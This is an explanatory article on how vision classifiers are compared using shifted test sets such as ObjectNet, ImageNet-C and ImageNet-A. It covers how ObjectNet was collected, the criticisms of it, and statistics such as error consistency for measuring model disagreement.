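# ObjectNet and other shifted image sets as tests of how vision models differ

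## Image classifiers, shifted test sets and inductive bias

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one name from a fixed list of object classes. Modern classifiers are neural networks. Developers train them by adjusting millions of numerical weights until the network gives the right names for a large set of labelled images, rather than by writing rules to distinguish a teapot from a kettle. They then measure how often the network correctly names test images that were not used in training.

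For a long time, researchers mostly collected test images in the same way as training images. In a shifted test set, the images differ systematically from the training images. ObjectNet is one such set, made up of object photographs with controlled changes of background, rotation and viewpoint. Two classifiers with the same score on images like the training ones can give quite different answers on shifted ones. Many researchers take that as a sign that the two differ in some deeper way, but this inference is less obvious than it looks.

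### ImageNet and its scores

Most of this work starts from ImageNet, a database of more than 14 million labelled photographs organised by the nouns of WordNet, a lexical database of English. Classifiers usually train on a subset built for an annual contest, which *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes. The subset has 1,000 classes, none of which contains another, and some are very narrow, including 120 breeds of dog. The training set holds 1,281,167 images, between 732 and 1,300 per class. The validation set has 50,000 images, 50 per class, and the test set has 100,000, whose labels the organisers kept to themselves. Outsiders can score a model on the test set only by submitting it, so researchers commonly use the validation set as their test set, as *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014)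 did for most of its experiments.

The organisers searched several image search engines for the WordNet synonyms of each class, repeated the searches in other languages, including Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian, and paid crowd workers to confirm that each picture showed the class. They gathered the validation and test images by the same procedure and divided them at random, which makes the validation set an in-distribution test set. If people tend to post photographs of mugs standing upright on a table, the mugs in both sets will tend to be positioned that way.

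Most of ImageNet's labels are correct, but some are wrong. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images by hand and found five errors; Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or Impossible*, cite a later estimate of around 6% for the validation set. Part of the problem is that each image has only one label, even if it shows several things. An image labelled "strawberry" may also contain an apple, and a classifier cannot tell which of the two the annotators had in mind.

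For that reason the contest let a classifier name five classes per image. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images whose correct label is among the five highest-scoring classes, and top-1 accuracy is the share whose correct label scores highest. In 2012 a deep network from the University of Toronto, now usually called AlexNet, won with a top-5 error of 16.4%, against 26.2% for the runner-up, and neural networks became the dominant approach in the field. Researchers now mostly compare top-1 accuracy. *MAPS* (2026), a paper that probes twenty pretrained networks, lists 56.52% for AlexNet, 76.13% for ResNet-50 and 84.06% for ConvNeXt-Base.

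The same list gives accuracies of 69.78% for GoogLeNet and 69.76% for ResNet-18, a difference of ten images out of 50,000. Each network gets about 15,000 images wrong, but the accuracies don't show whether they are the same images.

### Three things that can shift

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) explains that training and test images come from the same distribution when the same processes generate and sample both sets. Any departure from this is a distribution shift, and the term covers situations that have little in common.

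In covariate shift, the distribution of images, p(image), changes, but the probability of a label given the image, p(label | image), stays the same. For example, a chair lying on its side on a bathroom floor is a rare sight in ImageNet, but it is still a chair. ObjectNet and similar sets aim to produce this kind of shift, and "shifted" refers to it from here on.

Class frequencies can also change while the images within each class look the same. A model that is right on 90% of dogs and 50% of mugs scores 70% on a test set with equal numbers of each. If four in five images show mugs, it scores 58%, though the images are no harder. A test set that covers only some of the 1,000 classes can have this effect by accident, so a fair comparison also scores the model on the same classes in the familiar set.

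Some images show classes that the model never learned. A classifier with no output for "giraffe" cannot name a giraffe, and at best it can give a low confidence score. Researchers study this problem as out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, a confusing name because shifted test sets of familiar classes are also called OOD. If two such classifiers label a giraffe differently, both are wrong, so their disagreement is a different problem from one of them failing to recognise a chair, a class they both learned.

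### Inductive bias

Unfamiliar images can reveal which rule a model has learned when several rules work equally well on familiar ones. In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could solve this task in at least three ways: by shape, by counting white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. All three also work on new images made in the same way, so an in-distribution test cannot show which one the network uses. Machine-learning researchers call this underspecification. When the experimenters moved the shapes around, the network's accuracy fell to chance because it had learned to go by position.

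The network was fully connected, so every pixel fed into every unit of the first layer through a separate weight. According to the paper, a convolutional network's design would have prevented it from using position. The training data fit all three rules equally well, so something other than the data determined which one the network learned.

The computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined inductive bias in 1980, in a passage quoted by Gordon and Desjardins, as any basis for choosing one generalisation over another "other than strict consistency with the instances", meaning the training examples. A learner needs such a bias because, for any rule that fits the training images and calls a new picture a star, another rule fits them just as well and calls it a moon. Mitchell held that "the power of a generalization system follows directly from its biases", a line that Meding and colleagues use as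 an epigraph. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020) makes the same point using the no-free-lunch theorem, under which no learning algorithm is completely general-purpose because each generalises better on some distributions and worse on others.

Researchers disagree about whether inductive bias includes training data. For Meding and colleagues, it consists of the assumptions and choices made before the model receives any data. *The Relativity of Induction* (2020) lists architecture, initial weights, optimisation algorithm, regularisation, early stopping and loss function, but not data. Geirhos and colleagues count training data as one of four components, along with architecture, loss function and optimisation. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) includes data augmentation, the practice of adding rotated or zoomed copies of the training images, on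 the grounds that someone must already know which changes leave the object the same.

*Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) shows why the boundary between inductive bias and data is blurry. It defines inductive bias as the factors other than the data, but studies initial weights that themselves come from data. Its method, meta-learning, trains on many small tasks to find starting weights from which a network can learn the next task quickly. In one experiment, four architectures had to learn a new concept, such as "red and striped", from five example images. Starting from random weights, they reached between 63.5% and 71.7% accuracy after 200 training steps. From meta-learned weights, they reached between 82.3% and 85.8% after a single step, so the gap between the best and the worst architecture shrank from about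 eight points to under four. These were small networks working on 32-by-32-pixel images, and the result does not carry over directly to ImageNet models. Still, it shows that earlier data can account for much of what people credit to architecture. A network pretrained on a huge image collection and then adapted to ImageNet also starts from weights shaped by earlier data.

The narrower usage is better for comparing models. If inductive bias included training data, any two models trained on different images would have different inductive biases by definition, and the term would not distinguish disagreements caused by architecture from those caused by data. From here on, inductive bias therefore means the architecture, the objective (the quantity that training maximises or minimises) and the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights). It does not include training data, including pretraining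 data.

### Four families of models

Convolutional networks such as AlexNet and the ResNets slide filters across the image and use the same weights at every position, so a pattern that triggers a filter in one part of the image also triggers it elsewhere. Each filter covers only a small neighbourhood, and later layers combine the local patterns into larger ones.

Vision transformers cut the image into square patches and turn each patch into a vector. An operation called self-attention then lets each patch use information from every other patch, from the first layer onwards. Vision transformers build in fewer assumptions about images than convolutional networks do, and even need an explicit code for where each patch came from. Fewer built-in assumptions usually mean that a model needs more data, and *On Inductive Biases for Machine Learning in Data Constrained Settings* (2023) notes that vision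 transformers require more of it to match convolutional networks.

Self-supervised models learn without class labels. DINOv2 trains a "student" network to match the output of a "teacher" network, while the masked autoencoder (MAE) learns to fill in hidden parts of an image. The pretraining method strongly affects what information such a model retains. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) tested how well a simple classifier could tell from a model's internal activations whether two image patches belong to the same object. Always giving the more common answer yields a baseline accuracy of 72.6%. The classifier exceeded 90% with DINOv2's activations but barely beat the baseline with MAE's, although both networks were large vision transformers.

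Image-text models such as OpenAI's CLIP train on images paired with text. One network turns the image into a vector, another does the same for the text, and training moves matching pairs closer together. To classify an image, CLIP compares the image's vector with the vectors for the class names and returns the nearest class name. This requires no labelled training images for the task. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) reports 68.38% accuracy on ImageNet for the CLIP model ViT-L/14 used in this way.

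The four families overlap because "convolutional" and "transformer" describe an architecture, while "self-supervised" and "image-text" describe a way of training. The CLIP model just mentioned is both a vision transformer and an image-text model. Comparing it with an ordinary ResNet-50 means changing the architecture, the objective and the training data at once.

### Representation and readout

Suppose a picture shows a mug lying upside down on a bed. A typical vision transformer receives a square crop of 224 by 224 pixels and cuts it into 256 patches of 14 by 14 pixels. Each patch becomes a vector, and each layer updates every vector using the others. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) describes a common final step, averaging the 256 final vectors into one. This vector, z, is the network's representation of the picture, a long list of numbers with no labels attached yet.

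The readout supplies the name. In its simplest form it holds a list of weights w and a constant b for every class, and it computes

score(class) = w(class) · z + b(class),

where the dot means "multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up". It does this 1,000 times and returns the class with the highest score.

Because the two parts are separable, researchers can freeze the network and fit a new linear readout, called a linear probe, on top. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* fits one on only 50 training images per class. Probes can be very accurate. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* reports 86.6% on ImageNet for a single-layer readout on DINOv2, which was trained without class labels, and *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) claims a record 89.3% for its developers' model.

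If the model labels the upside-down mug "bucket", the error could have two causes, and we can't tell which from the label alone. Perhaps z no longer contains the information that distinguishes a mug from a bucket, in which case no readout could recover it. Or perhaps z still contains that information but lies in a region where weights fitted to upright mugs give "mug" a low score.

The choice of readout alone can change accuracy by several percentage points. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) froze a vision transformer with 307 million parameters and attached probes at three points within its last layer. Depending on the probe's position, average accuracy over 18 data sets ranged from 64.3% to 68.2%, and accuracy on a set of sketches ranged from 40.3% to 48.4%. An eight-point gap between two models on sketches is therefore weak evidence, on its own,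 that they represent sketches differently.

### What the disagreement could mean

Two models may disagree more on shifted images than on familiar ones because they represent images differently, or because one is more accurate on hard images. Some of the increase can also come simply from lower accuracy, which leaves more room to differ. Two models that are each right on 90% of images can differ in correctness on at most 20% of them, while two that are each right on 60% can differ on as many as 80%. Researchers therefore use measures such as error consistency, which take accuracy into account.

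Researchers explain the remaining differences between models in three ways. The inductive-bias reading is that the models learned different rules for recognising objects, and that these differences show up on shifted images but not on familiar ones. The robustness reading is that the models rely on much the same rules but one keeps working where the other fails, so the weaker model should also make most of the stronger one's mistakes. Meding and colleagues emphasise the difficulty of the images. Nearly all models get the easy images right and the hardest ones wrong, so the mix of difficulty in a test set largely determines how much any two models can disagree.

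## How ObjectNet and other shifted image sets are built

People seldom post photographs of a kettle lying on its side in a bedroom, so even a huge collection gathered from the web contains few such pictures. In *ObjectNet* (2019), Barbu, Mayo and colleagues argued that classifiers exploit these habits. If the chairs in a collection nearly always stand upright in living rooms, a classifier can use the room and the pose to help identify a chair. Experimental scientists add controls to deal with such accidental clues. The group wanted to do the same for photographs, so they paid people to take the pictures they needed.

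### Photographing household objects to order

The researchers began with a list of 420 common household objects. They removed 55 for reasons such as being hard to move (beds), unsafe to handle (fire alarms) or understood differently by different workers (armbands). They removed another 52, such as golf clubs, because too few homes had them. That left 313 classes, of which 113 are also in ImageNet.

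Workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, photographed objects in their own homes with their own phones. For each photograph, the software randomly chose one of four rooms (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom), one of three camera positions (above the object, at 45 degrees, or from the side) and one of 50 rotations of the object. The researchers had spread the rotations evenly over a sphere, then moved any that were close to the equator or a pole exactly onto it.

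Each worker saw ten object names and either picked an object they had on hand or asked for ten more names. This alone would have filled the set with objects that most people own, so the software offered a class less often as more pictures of it came in. Each name was one to four words long and appeared without a picture, because a picture of a mug, for example, would have led people to look for a similar mug. The researchers supplied rough sketches only for forks and spoons, because people disagreed so much about which side was which.

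The pose was the hardest thing to explain to workers. The software showed a rectangular box with labelled faces, such as the front and top of a chair. A short animation turned the box from the object's everyday position to the requested one, and a second animation showed where to hold the camera. The box then stayed on the phone's screen, over the live camera picture, while the worker lined the object up with it. In about a third of the tasks, a rotated model of a car served as an extra cue. ObjectNet has no cars, so the model revealed nothing about the objects being photographed. Workers matched the requested pose to within about 20 degrees. They had no instructions for keeping an object in an awkward position, so some held it and others propped it up.

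The 5,982 workers submitted 95,824 images. The researchers had every image checked by hand and kept 50,000, as many as in the ImageNet validation set. About 23% of the submissions were photographs of a screen, taken by workers who did not have the object and displayed a picture of it instead. The researchers rejected these because they are very easy for models to recognise. They also rejected the 20% that came from workplaces where many workers shared the same rooms and the 10% that showed the wrong room, a face or private information. Some images had more than one problem. The checkers rejected only clear violations, since a stricter rule would have removed the pictures that people find hard to recognise.

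Four rooms, three camera positions and 50 rotations make 600 combinations. A class has about 160 images on average, so a typical class covers at most about a quarter of them. ObjectNet controls for these factors by randomising them, so across the whole set, knowing that a picture shows a kitchen barely helps predict whether it shows a mug. But two pictures of mugs usually differ in the mug, the room, the light and the pose all at once, so a model's failure on one of them can't be attributed to any single change.

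### No training set, and a red border

Barbu and colleagues released ObjectNet only as a test set, because training and test images gathered in the same way can share regularities that a large model picks up but a person would never notice. The licence also forbids using ObjectNet images to adjust a model's weights. The researchers broke this rule themselves in one experiment, when they retrained a classifier's last layer.

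Every ObjectNet image has a red border one pixel wide, which testers must remove before giving the image to a model. The border is meant to reveal when test images have leaked into training data, which can happen by accident when training sets are gathered from the web. Researchers found, for example, that ImageNet overlapped with a popular collection of bird photographs, which put some published results in doubt. Because the bordered ObjectNet images are online, anyone can use a reverse image search to check whether a training set includes them.

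### The drop in accuracy

Barbu and colleagues tested six classifiers trained on ImageNet, each a top performer of its year: AlexNet (2012), VGG-19 (2014), ResNet-152 (2016), Inception-v4 (2017), and NASNet-A and PNASNet-5L (both 2018). On the 113 classes the two sets share, top-1 and top-5 accuracy were both 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. These classes are slightly harder than the average ImageNet class. The newer models did better on both sets, but the gap hardly shrank.

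Seven human annotators were about 95% accurate when asked which objects were present in these pictures. The images they consistently got wrong showed unusual examples of an object or angles that hid what it was.

Accuracy also varied widely between classes. ResNet-152 correctly classified 60% to 80% of plungers, safety pins and drills, but fewer than 5% of French presses, pitchers and plates.

The researchers measured how each control affected ResNet-152's accuracy. The gap between the best and worst settings was about 15 points for background, 20 for rotation and 15 for viewpoint. When they kept only the favourable conditions, accuracy mostly returned to its ImageNet level. They concluded that the three controls explain much of the drop.

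These gaps are probably too large. The researchers ranked the settings within each class from most to least accurate and then averaged across classes, so the best setting could be the kitchen for mugs and the bedroom for hammers. But each class has only about 40 images per background, and ResNet-152 gets 29% of the images right overall. With so few images, luck alone would put the best of four backgrounds more than ten points above the worst, even if backgrounds had no effect on the model's accuracy. The rotation gap is even less reliable, because each class has only about three images per rotation. Choosing the favourable conditions after seeing the results has the same flaw, since it also selects the lucky ones. Unusual rooms and poses may well make classifiers less accurate, but the figures of 15, 20 and 15 are better read as upper limits than as measurements.

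Barbu and colleagues also list what their controls do not cover. All the objects are indoor things that a person can pick up, so none is very large, very small, dangerous or fixed to a wall. Because some are easier to rotate than others, pose still gives some information about class. Some are also more likely to appear in a hand. Certain classes tend to come in certain colours, and the photographs may not cover the full range of shapes and textures within a class. The instructions named a room but did not say where in the room to put the object or how tidy the spot should be.

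### How much of the drop comes from clutter

That last omission is the basis of the main criticism of ObjectNet. Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, pointed out that an ImageNet photograph usually shows one object from close up, whereas many ObjectNet photographs show several. A classifier that answers "lamp" for a mug standing next to a lamp is marked wrong. ImageNet's strawberry and apple example has the same problem, but it occurs more often in ObjectNet. Borji complained that the original test mixed up two tasks, finding an object in a scene and naming it.

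Barbu and colleagues describe their images differently, saying that the objects are mostly centred and rarely hidden, and that many backgrounds are "not particularly cluttered". To settle the matter, Borji drew a box around the labelled object in all 18,574 images of the 113 shared classes and gave the models only what was inside.

Accuracy rose by about 10 to 15 points over the published ObjectNet results, which recovers between a quarter and a third of the drop. When Borji ran six networks on both versions with his own code, accuracy was 20 to 30 points higher inside the boxes than on the full images. Part of this larger gain may only reflect a lower baseline, since his scores on the full images were below the published ones, possibly because he did not average over several altered copies of each test image. The effect can be larger for a single class. Accuracy on bananas, one of the easiest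 classes inside the boxes, fell from 70.3% there to 26.88% in the full scene.

Borji estimated that even if the boxes raised accuracy 30 points above the best published results, the most he thought plausible, accuracy on ObjectNet would still be at least 15 points lower than on ImageNet. Something other than clutter makes these pictures hard, and odd poses and viewpoints are the obvious candidates.

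The gain may not come entirely from removing clutter. A network resizes whatever it receives to a fixed number of pixels, so cropping to a small mug also enlarges it. A smaller experiment by Borji helps a little. He took photographs of ten classes from MS COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and adapted three copies of a ResNet-18. One trained on full scenes, one on boxed objects and one on objects cut out along their outlines and placed on a dark background. Tested on the same kind of image they had trained on, they scored 66.9%, 78% and 80.3%, respectively. Surroundings seem to reduce accuracy even when a network has trained with them, so the mismatch between tidy training images and untidy test images can't be the only reason boxes help. With 300 test images, though, the difference between the last two scores is only about seven images.

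Clutter can mislead a comparison of two models. If a photograph contains both a mug and a lamp, one model may answer "mug" and the other "lamp". Only one answer matches the label, yet both models may recognise mugs and lamps well and differ only in which object they name. Borji suggested labelling every object in each picture so that a test could give credit for any correct name.

He also found problems that drawing a box around the object can't fix. A few objects are mislabelled, including a pillow, a skirt and a tray. Some classes, such as bath towels, bed sheets and dishrags, are hard to tell apart. Some objects, including a tennis racket and a shovel, are extremely hard for people to recognise. Part of the disagreement between models on ObjectNet must come from images like these, where getting the "right" answer is mostly luck.

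### Other ways to shift an image

ObjectNet shifts its images by changing how the photographs are taken. Other sets alter existing photographs, use drawings instead, or select unusual images from a larger pool. The table below compares them. Most of the image and class counts come from *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) and *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026), two papers that use several of the sets as tests.

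| Set | What changes | What stays the same | Images and classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ObjectNet | Room, pose and camera position, chosen at random | Ordinary photographs of household objects | 50,000 images, 313 classes, 113 of them in ImageNet |
| ImageNetV2 | The photographs, all newly collected | The collection method, as nearly as possible | 10,000 images per version, 1,000 classes |
| ImageNet-C | Noise, blur, weather effects or compression, added by computer | The original photograph and its label | All 1,000 classes |
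| ImageNet-R | The medium: paintings, embroidery, toys and so on | The object classes | 30,000 images, 200 classes |
| ImageNet-Sketch | The medium: black-and-white sketches | The object classes | About 50,000 images, 1,000 classes |
| ImageNet-A | The selection: only photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong | Unaltered photographs of ImageNet classes | 7,500 images, 200 classes |
| ImageNet-O | The classes, which lie outside the 1,000 | Unaltered photographs | No ImageNet classes |
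| The 17 sets of Geirhos and colleagues (2021) | A different change in each set, such as silhouettes, reduced contrast or added noise | A short list of broad classes | 17 separate sets |

Of the shifted sets, ImageNetV2 differs least from ImageNet. Its makers followed the original procedure as closely as they could, but Borji reports that the best models still lost about 11 points on it. New photographs can therefore lower scores considerably even when nobody intends a shift. The loss on ObjectNet is about four times as large.

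With ImageNet-C, a tester can show a model the same photograph with and without fog, so any change in the model's answer is due to the fog. No other set in the table isolates a cause so cleanly, but the fog is artificial. Borji cites a study by Taori and colleagues of 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions, which found that robustness to synthetic changes only weakly predicts robustness to natural ones, so a model that copes well with added noise may still fail on a chair lying on its side.

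Drawings have the opposite weakness. A sketch of a teapot lacks the colour, surface texture, shading and usual background of a photographed one, so any of these could explain why a model fails on it. The 17 sets that Geirhos and colleagues assembled in 2021 test different changes separately. Some alter photographs in graded steps, for instance by gradually lowering the contrast. Others remove or replace one kind of information, such as silhouettes, which keep only an object's outline. One set consists of cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one class with the texture of another. People classified the same images, so researchers can compare a model's mistakes with human ones.

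ImageNet-O is a test of out-of-distribution detection, so it can't show whether two models recognise the same objects.

The wording used to test an image-text model can also affect its results. A model such as CLIP compares an image with a phrase, and *Finetune Like You Pretrain* adapted the phrase to the image set. For ImageNet-Sketch it used "This is a sketch of a" followed by the class name, and for ImageNet-R it described the image as an artistic rendering. These phrases included information about the kind of shift. A ResNet trained on ImageNet takes no text input, so part of an image-text model's lead on drawings could come from the phrase.

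Because the sets change different things, they can rank the same two models differently, so which model is more robust depends on the kind of change. *DINOv3* (2025), which introduces the successor to DINOv2, compares encoders (networks that turn an image into a representation) by fitting a linear probe to each on ImageNet. EVA-CLIP, which learned by matching images with text, and AIMv2, which learned by predicting both pixels and text, tie at 87.9% on the ImageNet validation set. EVA-CLIP scores higher on ObjectNet (71.9% to 69.0%) and ImageNet-A (81.6% to 74.5%). AIMv2 scores higher on sketches (67.1% to 64.0%) and makes fewer errors under the distortions of ImageNet-C.

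### Images selected because one model fails on them

ImageNet-A requires particular caution because its selection method builds one network's weaknesses into the set. Its makers ran candidate photographs through a single ResNet-50 and kept those that it misclassified. The pictures are still real and unaltered, and they do contain unusual objects, angles and backgrounds.

Building a test set from the images one model gets wrong biases comparisons against that model. In a made-up example, two models each classify 750 out of 1,000 photographs correctly. Both fail on 100 of them, and each fails alone on another 150. If a "hard" set consists of the 250 photographs that the first model got wrong, the first model scores 0% on it, while the second gets 150 right, or 60%. The models tied on the full set but differ by 60 points on this one, and filtering with the second model instead would have reversed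 the gap.

A low score for that ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A is therefore almost no evidence of how it compares with other models. Networks that resemble it probably score low too, since they are likely to share some of its mistakes, while a network with quite different weaknesses is affected less. ImageNet-A is a reasonable test for finding differences from a ResNet-50, but a bad one for measuring how common those differences are or for ranking models that vary in how closely they are related to the ResNet-50 used as the filter.

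Meta's Perception Encoder, an image-text model described in *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025), classifies 92.6% of the selected images correctly, so they are not inherently too hard. ObjectNet avoids this problem because no classifier was used to choose which photographs to keep. The one partial exception is that Barbu and colleagues removed photographs of screens on the grounds that models find them easy, but that rule applied to a type of image rather than to a particular network's answers.

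### Whether ObjectNet still separates strong models

Models from 2019 scored at least 40 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, but the best recent ones do far better. Bolya and colleagues report that the largest Perception Encoder scores 88.2% on the 113 shared classes, working zero-shot by matching images to class names as CLIP does. It scores 85.4% on the ImageNet validation set. This doesn't make ObjectNet the easier set, since ImageNet has 1,000 classes and many of them, such as its dog breeds, are hard to tell apart. But the result does show that image classifiers don't always have the large gap seen in 2019.

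The usual version of ObjectNet barely separates the best models. SigLIP 2, a rival image-text model from Google, scores 88.0% in the same comparison. The 0.2-point difference is about 37 of 18,574 photographs, which could be due to chance.

Bolya and colleagues noticed that the 113-class version favours models that are good at ImageNet's own categories, so they also tested on all 313 classes. Perception Encoder fell to 79.0%, SigLIP 2 to 78.1% and InternVL-C, an older and larger model, to 67.2%. InternVL-C trailed Perception Encoder by 11.8 points on the full set, up from 7.6 on the shared classes. The full set thus still leaves room for improvement and separates the models more widely.

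Even the short version of ObjectNet helps distinguish models across a wider field. *DINOv3* compares nine encoders under one protocol, and all of them score between 84.8% and 89.3% on the ImageNet validation set, a spread of 4.5 points. On ObjectNet the spread is nearly 26 points, from 54.5% for Franca, a self-supervised model trained on open data, to 80.2% for Perception Encoder. The top three models are within two points of each other, with DINOv3 at 79.0% and SigLIP 2 at 78.6%, while DINOv2 scores 66.4%.

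Perception Encoder scores 88.2% on ObjectNet zero-shot and 80.2% with a linear probe. Both scores use the same encoder, but the readout differs, and the number of classes the model has to choose among may differ too. The eight-point gap is larger than the gap between many of the models in these tables, so ObjectNet scores from different papers are not comparable unless the papers used the same procedure.

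### Tuning and contamination

Developers now check ObjectNet scores while they build their models. Bolya and colleagues chose their training recipe step by step, keeping the data fixed and tracking the average score on six test sets, including ObjectNet. One step added heavier random cropping, changes of brightness and mirrored images, and it raised the average by 0.7 points and the ObjectNet score by 2.4. This respects the licence, because no weights are adjusted using ObjectNet photographs. But choosing among recipes by their test scores still fits the model to the test, if only loosely. Barbu and colleagues foresaw this danger and suggested that their largely automated system would let researchers collect a replacement set at regular intervals.

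A more direct worry is that a model has already seen the photographs. Perception Encoder trained on 5.4 billion publicly available images with accompanying text. ObjectNet has been online since 2019, so a collection that large may contain some of its images, either as original files or as copies in articles and blog posts. The one-pixel red border on ObjectNet images helps an auditor find such copies but doesn't stop a model from learning from them. Shrinking a photograph to a few hundred pixels across nearly erases the border, and random cropping often cuts it off. A model can score high on ObjectNet whether or not it trained on these images, and only a search of the training data can establish whether it did.

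Training on billions of web images changes what the test measures, even if none of the test pictures are among them. The web includes second-hand listings that show kettles on carpets and chairs from above. ObjectNet is shifted relative to ImageNet, so its pictures are unfamiliar to a ResNet-152 trained only on ImageNet, but they may be fairly ordinary for a model trained on much of the public web. If those two models disagree about an upside-down mug, the reason may be that one was trained on more pictures of upside-down mugs.

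## Measuring disagreement when accuracies differ

The simplest way to compare two classifiers is to measure the share of images on which they give different labels. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of such measures, calls this share disagreement or churn. It is easy to compute and doesn't require the correct labels, but it depends heavily on the models' accuracy. Two models that are both right about an image must give it the same label, but when both are wrong their labels can differ, because there are hundreds of possible wrong labels. So when both models make more errors on a shifted test set, they usually disagree more, even if their errors are as closely related as before.

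Researchers often start by comparing only whether each model is right or wrong about an image. Two models agree on correctness when both are right or both are wrong, whatever labels they give.

### Agreement beyond chance

Accurate models agree on correctness most of the time even if they have nothing in common. If one model has accuracy p, the other has accuracy q, and their errors are independent, the expected agreement is

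e = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

The first term is the share of images that both models get right, and the second is the share that both get wrong. If two models are each 95% accurate, e is 0.905, so we couldn't tell from 90% agreement whether they work alike.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure called error consistency, written κ, to correct for this. They adapted it from Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that there could be:

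κ = (observed agreement − e) / (1 − e).

A κ of 1 means the models are right and wrong on exactly the same images. At 0, they agree as often as independent models would. Below 0, they agree less often than that, so each tends to succeed where the other fails.

A high κ doesn't prove that two models use the same method. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with two sorting programs, Quicksort and Mergesort, which use different procedures but always return the same list. They consider similar errors necessary for similar strategies, but not sufficient.

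Suppose two models each score 80% on familiar images and 40% on shifted ones, and κ is 0.6 on both sets. On the familiar images, e is 0.68, so the observed agreement is 0.68 + 0.6 × 0.32 = 0.872. On the shifted images, e is 0.52 and the observed agreement is 0.52 + 0.6 × 0.48 = 0.808.

| | Familiar images | Shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each model | 80% | 40% |
| κ | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Disagreement on correctness | 12.8% | 19.2% |
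| Both right | 73.6% | 30.4% |
| Both wrong | 13.6% | 50.4% |
| Disagreement on labels, if the models give different labels on half of the images both get wrong | 19.6% | 44.4% |

Disagreement on correctness has grown by half and disagreement on labels has more than doubled, but the models' errors are no less related. Most of the growth in label disagreement comes from images that both models get wrong.

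With κ still at 0.6, disagreement on correctness rises as accuracy falls, peaking at 20% when both models are right half the time. It then declines, reaching 12.8% when both score 20%.

The survey credits Fort and colleagues with another correction, which divides label disagreement by one model's error rate. In the example, this gives 0.98 on the familiar images (19.6 / 20) and 0.74 on the shifted ones (44.4 / 60). Compared with the familiar images, the models are more alike on the shifted images by this measure, less alike by raw disagreement, and equally alike by κ.

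*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) offers a more intuitive way to read κ. It treats the second model as if it copied the first model's result, right or wrong, on a random share of the images and was right or wrong independently on the rest. If the two models are equally accurate, κ equals the share copied, so a κ of 0.6 is what we would see if the second model copied 60% of its results.

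### The limits on κ

Geirhos and colleagues write that κ "corrects for accuracy but is not independent from it". If two models have different accuracies p and q, the more accurate one must be right on some images that the other gets wrong. Observed agreement therefore can't exceed 1 − |p − q|, which limits how high κ can be. Observed agreement also can't fall below |p + q − 1|.

The ceiling on κ matters most when a shift hurts one model more than the other. Suppose two models score 80% and 75% on familiar images and 70% and 40% on shifted ones, and the stronger model is right on every image that the weaker one gets right. Then κ is at its maximum on both sets, but that maximum falls from 0.86 to 0.44. The wider accuracy gap accounts for the whole drop, though the lower figure could be mistaken for evidence that the models have learned different rules.

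If only one model is perfect, κ is 0 whatever the other's accuracy. If both are perfect, κ is undefined because there are no errors to compare. Klein and colleagues also found that in many published comparisons between networks and people, the accuracies differ so much that κ could only have been very small. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) repeats their warning that the maximum κ depends on the accuracy gap.

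When two models have equal accuracy, κ can reach 1, but it can reach −1 only if both score 50%. Two models that each score 80% must both be right on at least 60% of images, so their κ can't go below −0.25. Klein and colleagues therefore overstate the range when they write that κ can take any value from −1 to 1 when the accuracies are equal.

One possible remedy is to measure where the observed disagreement lies between the lowest and highest values that the two error rates allow, which the survey calls min-max-normalised disagreement. In the 70% and 40% example it would be zero, meaning the closest possible match, provided that the models also gave the same wrong label whenever both were wrong. Whether this measure is better than κ depends on whether a difference in accuracy should count as a difference between models. Klein and colleagues think it reasonably can. But keeping the accuracy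 gap separate helps in judging whether two models learned different rules, and the safest course is to report the share of images in each of four groups: both models right, both wrong, only the first right, and only the second right.

### Comparing the wrong labels

If both models misclassify a photograph of a bear, κ counts this as agreement even if one answers "cat" and the other "book". In *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2024) use a similar example to argue for a second measure, misclassification agreement. It measures how often two models give the same wrong label on the images they both get wrong, again corrected for chance. The chance level depends on how often each model uses each label on these images. For example, if each model answers "lamp" on a fifth of them, "lamp" contributes 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 to the expected agreement.

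In the worked example, the models give the same wrong label on half of their shared errors. If chance alone would produce 5% agreement, misclassification agreement is (0.50 − 0.05) / 0.95, or about 0.47.

Misclassification agreement and κ can lead to different conclusions. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) applied both to photographs distorted in graded steps. At one low level of contrast, κ between human participants was exceptionally high, but misclassification agreement on low-contrast images was comparatively low, so people can evidently fail on the same images while giving different wrong labels.

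The measure is reliable only when the two models share many errors. With 1,000 images, the models in the worked example share 136 errors on the familiar set and 504 on the shifted one, so the figure for the familiar set is much less certain. Xu, Dickens and colleagues found the measure less informative on undistorted images for this reason. In ObjectNet's cluttered scenes, a shared error may also just mean that both models correctly named a neighbouring object.

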